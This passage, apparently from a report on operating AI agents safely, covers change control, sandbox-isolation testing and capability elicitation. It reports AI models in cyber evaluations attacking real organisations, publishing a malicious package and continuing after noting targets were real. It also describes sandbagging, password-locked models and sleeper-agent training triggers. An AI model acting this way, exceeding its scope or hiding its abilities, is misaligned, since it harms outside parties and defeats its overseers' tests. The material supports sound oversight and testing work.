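An operator can't hold a meeting about every edit, so it has to decide in advance which changes require a new approval. Any change that could supply a missing condition for an action should count, as should a change to a safeguard or to who can influence the agent. For most agents, that means a new approval when:

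- the model changes version, which also calls for new tests of what it can do;
- a tool appears, gains a function or gets a new description;
- a credential opens more than before, including when someone enables a new service or promotes the account behind it;
- the sandbox can reach a new address;
- the agent begins to keep memory, or to read text from a new group of strangers;
- another system begins to act on the agent's output;
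- someone removes or rewrites a safeguard.

If a change only removes access from the agent, staff can usually make it at once and record it afterwards. In an emergency, nobody should need permission to disconnect the agent. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians spent the 45 minutes trying to repair SMARS while it was still trading.

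### Removing unused functions and comparing automatically

NIST's catalogue also calls for regular reviews in which operators disable or remove functions they don't need. An agent's logs show which tools it has called, but the retailer's harness keeps them for only 30 days, so a tool the agent uses once a quarter would look unused. With 90 days of logs, Marsh's team could remove every tool that doesn't appear in them and restore one if somebody asks for it. Staff would occasionally have to wait an hour for a tool, which seems acceptable.

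The team should confirm each removal by trying the function on a dummy record. Knight intended to delete Power Peg from eight servers but succeeded on only seven.

A script can do most of the auditing. Every hour it reads the model version, the hashes of the instructions and tool descriptions, the permissions of each credential and the network rules, and compares them with the baseline. It then checks whether an approved request explains each difference. If none does and the agent has gained access, the script can suspend the credential at once. It can report smaller differences to a named person whose job includes reading the reports. Without such a person, they may be ignored, as Knight's 97 emails were. People also stop reading reports that are usually false alarms.

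The script should also test credentials, because comparing settings would not have exposed the problem with the Maps keys. Each night it can try every credential on services that the credential should not open and check that each attempt fails. The owner of a Maps key could have run this test by sending Gemini the same request for a list of models that Truffle Security's researchers sent. A script written in 2022 would not have included Gemini, which did not exist yet, so the script should take its list of services from the project itself. That way, each night's test includes any newly enabled service.

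### Change control and the speed of AI releases

Until 2026, a cloud company needed permission before it could significantly change a service that US federal agencies used. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that companies could switch to notifying agencies instead. FedRAMP wanted agencies to get new capabilities without undue delay, and the old rule had been one of the main reasons companies built separate versions of their services for the government. It still expects companies to manage changes strictly.

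Delaying updates can also make a system less safe. An operator that takes a month to approve every update will run software with known flaws in the meantime, which would have been reckless in the weeks after the Log4j flaw became public. Staff may also bypass a procedure they find too slow, leaving the record less accurate than it would have been under a less demanding one.

Sorting the changes saves much of the review time. Suppose the retailer runs 40 agents, and each has six changes a month to its model, tools, credentials or other items. Reviewing all 240 changes at half an hour each would take 120 hours, about three-quarters of one person's working month. If a script can show that nine in ten of the changes meet none of the conditions for a new approval, people need to review only the other 24, which takes 12 hours.

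For those 24, asking first matters most when the agent can do something irreversible. A notice that arrives ten days after a change is of little use if the agent deleted the customer records on the second day. The retailer could try a new model on a copy of the support desk with dummy tickets, and switch the live agent over once somebody has approved the results. If an agent only drafts internal summaries, the retailer can accept the update immediately and review it later in the week.

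The burden of a review also affects how honestly people describe a change. Boeing's tracking database recorded this worry about MCAS: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". Developers have a similar reason to call a new tool a revision of an old one if they expect the review to take six weeks of meetings, and much less reason if it takes an afternoon.

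## Testing whether an isolated system is isolated

The retailer's team has never tested the network rule that is supposed to limit its support agent to the ticketing system and the paging service. Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that builds environments for testing AI models, made a similar mistake, and in 2026 Claude models that should have been offline broke into the systems of real organisations over the internet. Neither company knew the connection was open until late July.

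### Four incidents in one environment

Before releasing its models, Anthropic used Irregular's environment to measure how well they could hack. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

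In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its text allowance.

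Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

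An internal research model lost its target when the environment switched the machine off after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system, downloaded files and left a script for controlling the system remotely. The model stopped after recognising the company's name.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's system leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the firm's live database.

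Three of the four conditions for these actions were in place before the exercises began. The models could plan an attack, they had tools to carry it out, and the outside systems had weak passwords or exposed credentials. The fourth was the open connection, which was not in anyone's records.

### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic started looking on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account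 on 30 July.

That first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents found six runs, four of which had hit the same company. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator, staff came across another set of runs that also turned out to have had internet access. The January incident was in that set.

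Anthropic attributes the gap to its reliance on agents for the search, but its choice of runs was also a weakness. It chose them based on its beliefs about internet access, which it had just learned were wrong.

The second search, which did not depend on them, covered about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and sub-agent logs. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

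Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small check on the search. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, so the result suggests that the search catches more than half of such incidents but doesn't show that it catches nearly all. The search's designers also knew what the four looked like. A stronger check would be to plant invented incidents without telling the designers. If the search found 59 out of 59 planted incidents, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those.

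Transcripts contain only what the model wrote and what its tools returned. If a program that the agent started connects to an outside server without reporting it in its output, the transcript may not show the connection. The network's logs would, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed those logs more thoroughly.

An operator who discovers an open connection can follow much the same order: stop the affected systems, search the records most likely to show an incident, tell the people harmed, then search again without assuming the first guess about where to look was right. This requires records, and the retailer's harness keeps tool calls for only 30 days, so in August the company could not have found an incident from January.

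### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told in their prompts that they were offline, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". By 31 August Anthropic had added two faults in the models themselves to its explanation. Its full assessment in September called these biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that it had based them on what the models said they believed.

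Two experiments on Mythos 5 changed the verdict most. In the first, researchers took the tool results that the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1%.

In the second, researchers restarted the model at chosen points in the incident and changed what it saw. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the package, it said the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. It dropped its original plan only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload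 the package in 22% of restarts.

A false belief therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. It explains even less of what Opus 4.7 did. When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real and that it had permission to attack the company. When researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

The assessment also weakened the most hopeful part of the July account, in which the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the stop in the original run may have been luck.

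These experiments are limited because the restarted runs contain edited text and the model's own earlier misbehaviour, either of which could affect what the model does next, and because language models graded most of the answers. Comparisons between conditions, such as the unchanged 45%, are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic also has an interest in how the public judges its models, although its revision made them look worse.

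In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks this is partly because it left out some of Mythos 5's training in respecting boundaries, and it now regards that omission as a mistake.

Anthropic commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which would have ended in early November. METR had apparently not published its findings by late November. Neither its list of updates nor the list of assessments in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* included a report on the incidents. This evidence is not conclusive, because the list of updates is incomplete. It includes METR's Senate testimony on the Hugging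 Face break-in but not METR's investigation of the break-in.

Operators can act before anyone determines what the models believed. Anthropic says the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a closed connection would have stopped a model whether it was reckless or mistaken.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with the company whose name matched the fictional target. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but says it missed this one through human oversight and that the real web address was not widely known. It attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue from a single scenario. That may be accurate for the matching name, but Anthropic's July account describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

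Other customers had the same problem. One of OpenAI's models attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, according to an OpenAI disclosure quoted in Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). Meta told The New York Times that its models had breached an organisation in a similar way (*How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*). Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and stopped each time after concluding that the system was real, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), published before Google's case was public, called the shared supplier a single point of failure.

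In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape". Irregular is right that the Claude models did not have to break any barrier, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their sandbox. But that makes the failure to notice the open connection harder to excuse, because a simple check can find an open connection but may well miss an unknown flaw.

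The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects security specialists' objections. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular had given no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way for outsiders to verify them. The post also omitted the number of incidents. Woodward noticed that the post gave three explanations for the matching name: someone overlooked it, the address was obscure, and new addresses appear all the time. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run. This would help most in the third case, but the post does not specify which explanation applied.

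Those criticisms are fair, but The Record was unfair to write that Irregular had not said whether it notified the affected organisations. The post says that Irregular made sure they were told.

A monitor in a sealed environment can check where traffic is going. Apart from the line to the model itself, any connection to an outside address means that something is wrong, whatever the model is doing with it. Irregular's best defence is that monitoring was difficult, because a hacking exercise is full of expected hostile activity that constantly sets off ordinary security software, and because the incidents came late, often hundreds of steps into a run. This would be a serious difficulty for a monitor that had to judge whether each attack was legitimate, but checking destinations doesn't require that judgment.

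Neither company seems to have taken responsibility for the check. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and neither had validated every route before the exercises began. Like the crews at Minot, both relied on a description of what they were receiving or handing over instead of verifying it.

### What a clean test proves

Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That makes it less surprising that nobody came across one by chance. Suppose that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and that the runs are independent of each other. The probability of at least one incident in *n* runs is then

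1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

which gives:

| Runs | Chance of seeing at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A company that did 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. It would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, 30,000 runs would take 34 years of running time, although a company can do many at once.

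If an event never happens in *n* independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without the event are therefore good evidence that it happens less than about once in 330 runs, but almost no evidence against a rate of once in 10,000.

The problem is worse than the table suggests. Irregular's figure is an upper limit, and a lower rate requires more runs. Anthropic first found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a company would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Irregular's and Anthropic's figures count different sets of runs, so they don't confirm each other. The runs also aren't independent. Four of Anthropic's seven came from one exercise with an unlucky name, and a company could repeat a different exercise 30,000 times without meeting that problem. A new model may also behave differently from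 the one that produced the clean record.

All of these figures measure how often a model goes through an open connection and attacks someone. Checking whether the connection is open is a separate and far easier test. If the misconfiguration was present whenever an exercise ran, trying once to load a web page from the right machine would have revealed it on the first day.

### Live anthrax shipped as dead

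A direct test can also give false reassurance if it is too weak. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had supplied as dead. Laboratories used killed spores for work such as developing detectors, and took fewer precautions with them than with live ones. Dugway used gamma radiation to kill the spores. Technicians then tried to grow bacteria from part of each batch, and if nothing grew, they treated the whole batch as dead.

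The Defense Department's review, *Inadvertent Shipment of Live Bacillus anthracis Spores by DoD* (2015), found that Dugway had been sending out live anthrax spores for more than a decade. It counted 86 laboratories that had received them, and the total rose as the search continued. More than half of the supposedly killed batches still in Dugway's stock contained live spores. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

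According to the review, the radiation did not reliably kill every spore, and the test that followed was not sensitive enough to detect a few survivors. Each military laboratory used its own methods, and scientists had not established how much radiation or testing was enough.

Testing only a sample can miss live spores in the rest of the batch. Suppose ten remain and technicians test a twentieth of the batch. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that all ten are there is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The batch is therefore more likely to pass than to fail, and finding no growth in the sample is poor evidence that the batch is sterile.

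Laboratories routinely check their tests with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result. For example, technicians could add ten live spores to a batch known to be dead and see how often the test finds them. If it usually finds nothing, they know not to rely on it. Sandbox tests need the same precaution, because a connection test can fail for reasons unrelated to isolation, such as a mistake in the script or an outside server that is down.

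### How to check a sandbox

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that Anthropic now follows and asks outside testers to adopt. Anthropic wrote them for hacking exercises, but most suit any agent that should be isolated.

The operator first runs a script inside the sandbox that tries to reach a server the operator owns on the public internet, along with any internal systems that should be out of bounds. Every attempt should fail. The operator then runs the same script from an ordinary computer, where the attempts should succeed. The operator can also open one forbidden route for a minute to check whether the script detects it.

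The script has to run from every machine the agent can get into, using every credential the agent can find. In two of the four incidents, the route out went through another machine in the exercise, so a test run only from the model's own machine could have passed while the environment was open. Those other machines correspond to the part of the batch that Dugway did not test.

People will not think of every way out of a sandbox, so Anthropic also recommends having the model look for one. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff should supervise it closely, keep the internet disconnected and preferably put the whole sandbox inside a second one. A failed escape is weaker evidence of isolation than a failed connection test, because another attempt might succeed, and a few failures cannot rule out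 a rare success. Anthropic therefore suggests testing at length before an evaluation that will run thousands of times.

Anthropic wants the isolation verified before every evaluation because the environment may have changed since the last test. For example, somebody may have edited a network rule, or a real business may have registered the fictional company's name. An agent that operates continuously has no separate runs, so its operator can add the connection test to the hourly script that compares the agent with its baseline.

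Testers should monitor the network during the run. Mythos 5 first reached the internet at about its 30th action and did not publish its package until about the 1,400th. An alarm at the first outside connection would have left more than 1,300 actions in which to end the run. Anthropic has since built a monitor that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also recommends that outside testers monitor the model's thinking, which can reveal a plan early. That thinking can also mislead a monitor that reads it, a risk that a rule about network addresses avoids.

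The wording of the prompt matters as well. In Anthropic's exercises, Claude was told, in effect, "You do not have internet access". When that claim proved false, the model had a reason to treat everything it found as pretence. Anthropic now recommends an instruction instead, "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions.

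Experiments on the incidents suggest that such limits help but become less effective as the task continues. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 near a harmful action and reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of cases. With three further steps between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An operator can repeat the limits throughout a long task but still has to rely on the network rule to block connections.

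The last recommendation is to make sure the task can be solved within its limits. Two of the models went looking elsewhere after their targets became unreachable, and Opus 4.7 did so after more than 1,800 actions without finding its target. The agent also needs a working way to give up. Researchers reran the research model's exercise and told the model it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four steps of finding its target gone. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single exercise, and most operators can easily provide a working exit.

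At the retailer, the connection test would take an afternoon to write. Helen Marsh's team could have the script try to reach one of the company's own servers on the internet, then the accounts and billing systems. Suppose the script reaches billing because a network engineer opened that route for a data migration in the autumn and forgot to close it. The AI system could then use the password that a colleague once pasted into a ticket to log in and reach the company's invoices. The engineer can close the route in minutes, and the team can change the inventory's note on the network from "read, not tried" to "tried", with the date.

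Even if every forbidden address is blocked, the agent can still send text outside the company, because Zendesk has to stay reachable and it sends the agent's replies to customers. The team would therefore be wrong to call the agent cut off. A connection test shows which systems the agent can contact directly, so the team has to check separately what those systems pass on.

### When the system needs the internet

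Complete isolation is not always practical. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do after release. Many business agents also have to search the web or call outside services.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, compared with the 30,000 implied by Irregular's figure. The exercises differed in too many ways to explain the gap, but it shows that a rate measured in one environment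 can badly mislead someone setting up another. The institute has stopped making internet access standard in such tests.

The institute told The Record that its investigation had found no harm, but knowing about the connection had not kept the model within its scope. Before allowing an unreleased model internet access, Anthropic now wants to establish with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. An operator can test this easily by setting up a dummy server that is not on the permitted list, telling the agent to contact it, and timing how long the monitor takes to end the run.

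## Testing what the model itself is able to do

An operator can look up a network rule or a token's scope, but no settings page lists what a model can do. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text and then on tasks with graded answers, and it ends up able to do many things that nobody specified. Developers, like everyone else, discover these abilities by giving the model tasks and seeing which ones it completes. Of the four conditions for an action, the model's ability is therefore the hardest to check.

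Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. A model can fail at a task it is able to do, for instance because the tester phrased the task badly or left out a tool. The model may also refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so the model could refuse one customer's request and answer the same request from another. A tester who gets a refusal learns about the model's safeguards but little about its abilities.

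### Ways to get more out of a model

The wording of a prompt used to make a large difference. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%. Current models reason without being asked, so a phrase like that probably adds much less now. The nearest equivalent is the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six effort levels on one set of puzzle games. With nothing else changed, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The model scored lowest at "low" effort and twice as high at "none", so a tester can't assume that each increase in effort helps.

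Tools can also improve a model's performance a lot. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reports that o4-mini's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 92.7% to 99.5% when it could run Python code, which means the share of wrong answers fell from 7.3% to 0.5%.

A third method is to let the model attempt the same task many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on repairing real programming faults. The model fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each. This method works only if something can identify the successful attempt, which automatic tests did here. An agent on a live system often gets that check from the system itself, because a deletion either goes through or returns an error.

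Testers can also improve the harness or train the model further on examples of the task. Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and is usually the most powerful method. Many operators can't use it because they rent a model whose weights they never see.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its original training. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and those that involved further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Somebody else can therefore make an operator's test result outdated at little expense by finding a better way to use the same model.

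### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal, so a player has to work out both by making moves. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline, which means that 70% is not the share of games solved. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both figures, along with a larger gap for one of Google's models:

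| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

For OpenAI's models, the two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains from earlier moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the older parts of a conversation when it gets too long.

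OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why memory matters so much in these tests. In July, the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move, with less and less of its history available. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

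An operator who had seen only the 70.3% result would have underrated GPT-6.2 Astra, and would probably have been running something closer to the version that scored 100%. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and recommends them to customers.

Raising the reasoning effort in the standard harness would not have revealed the gap. GPT-6 Astra's best score there was 62.7%, at maximum effort, but it scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none". A tester who varied only the effort would have seen scores level off in the low sixties and might reasonably have taken that for the model's limit. The best run in the adapted harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

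ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, told the technology news site The Decoder that it uses a standard harness, without any supplier's special settings, because a single setup keeps comparisons fair. That is the right choice for deciding which model is better, but the wrong one for finding out what a particular deployed system can do. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness let GPT-6 Astra use an ability it already had. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, so memory alone doesn't produce a near-perfect score. The games in the two tests were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

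Some harnesses do supply the answer, though. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score came from human knowledge of that game. A similar doubt applies when a company promotes its own harness. Strands Agents reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, against an official score of 30.16%. An operator should be cautious about using such figures to judge a model in other work, but the high figure is the relevant one if the operator plans to run the same harness on the same tasks.

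### The UK institute's hardest test network

Accidentally giving a model a credential can distort a test as much as a harness can. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which describes tests on a simulated network for practising attacks. Both models compromised the network without human help in every run that finished, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and put no defenders on the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

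The models had more access during the test than the institute had meant to give them, so the result overstates what they could do from the intended starting point. The success rate alone doesn't show by how much. To find out, the institute would have to remove the extra access and repeat the runs.

The error is unlikely to fully explain the models' success. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. Its failure is strong evidence of a real advance if Sol started with the same extra access, and weaker evidence otherwise.

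Most operators are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Suppose the retailer's team tests its support agent with a new read-only token, sees every deletion fail, and writes that the model "cannot delete tickets", when the token caused the failures. If somebody later installs a token with write access, people who rely on the note will wrongly believe that the agent still can't delete tickets. Before starting, a tester should list the credentials, tools and network routes in the test environment, as they would for a live agent, and keep the list with the result.

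### Password-locked models

If better prompts raise a model's score from 40% to 60%, a tester still doesn't know whether the model could have reached 90%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by hiding an ability in a model, so that the researchers know in advance how well the model can perform.

They start with a set of problems and two models, one weak and one strong. They then train a third model to imitate both:

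training set = {(problem, weak model's answer)} ∪ {(password + problem + password, strong model's answer)}

The resulting model does well when the password surrounds the problem and badly when it doesn't. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In the training examples with weak answers, the researchers left the password out of 20% of the problems and put a wrong one, such as a remark about swordfish, in the other 80%. Without the wrong passwords, the model might have learned to respond to any odd sentence. Changing the password made very little difference to the results.

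A second team can then try to recover the ability without the password. The share recovered is

(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model solves 10% of problems when locked, 50% with the password and 46% after elicitation, the team has recovered 36 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 90%.

Prompting often left much of the ability hidden, but training on a few good worked solutions was often enough to recover all of it. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. When the researchers had no worked solutions and could only mark the model's attempts right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This often worked too, but it was less reliable, partly because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

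These results are encouraging for developers, but they have two large limitations. The researchers created the locks themselves with fairly light training, and an ability hidden for some other reason may be harder to bring out. The method also works best when someone can write good solutions. Nobody can write them for tasks that no human can do, and a hidden ability would be most worrying on those tasks.

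*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later made password locks stronger by disrupting the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered its ability to write code.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one is able to, can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models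 too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A developer that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to settle that question, because it can train every model it tests and use the higher score. An operator without access to training can't do this and remains uncertain. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about. This is one reviewer's judgment, not a measurement, but it concerns a model that businesses can use today.

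### Triggers planted in training data

Someone who can influence a model's training data may be able to plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The trigger works much like a password, except that the person testing the model doesn't know it exists.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but often inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so it seemed safer in tests even though the behaviour remained.

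Planting a trigger may not require much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed about 250 documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and they did not test models as large as today's best. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a few bad documents have no effect in a huge training set.

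Ordinary tests miss planted triggers because the tester has no reason to type them. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible forms. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years. Running more everyday tasks won't set off a trigger that never occurs in them.

Detection works better when the tester can look inside the model. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a classifier that used internal activity to detect, almost perfectly, when Hubinger and colleagues' models were about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that this accuracy might be a side effect of how the researchers had made those models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on such models' tendency to memorise the planted examples. It extracts fragments of those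 examples and uses them to reconstruct working triggers, without the tester knowing in advance what to look for.

Both methods need the model's weights, and the scanner works best on triggers that always produce much the same output. A company that downloads an open model can run the scanner, and probably should if the model comes from an unfamiliar source, though a clean scan is only mildly reassuring. A company that rents a model through an API depends on the supplier to check for triggers, but it can still limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

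### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

If a model succeeds at a task once, such as breaking into a network, it is able to do that task, at least under those conditions. Evaluators disagree about what they can conclude from failures.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. There may always be a better prompt, harness or round of training that would elicit more from the model, and nobody can list them all.

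Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) take a more practical view in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, setting out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer identifies how the model might add to the danger, chooses simpler tasks that anyone capable of the harm could also do, and shows that the model fails them even after serious elicitation. If it does fail them, it is fair to conclude that it can't cause the harm. Engineers accept similar arguments about bridges and aircraft, where absolute proof isn't available either.

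The practical view seems right when a model fails by a wide margin. Rephrasing a request will not enable a model that can't write a working ten-line program to take over a hardened network. The argument weakens as the margin shrinks, and the margin can shrink quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out that autumn, a model with a suitable harness could score 99.9%.

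Barnett and Thiergart's objection is stronger near a dangerous threshold, and OpenAI's practice reflects this. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule that level out, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. The UK institute later judged that its own results supported the "Critical" rating.

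A record of a failed test should describe the effort made to elicit the capability, for example "Failed in 40 attempts at maximum reasoning effort, with our harness and no further training, on 3 December 2026." Writing only "not capable" omits the details later readers need to judge the result. The safe default when deciding what permissions to give the model is still to assume that it has the capability.

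### What an operator can test

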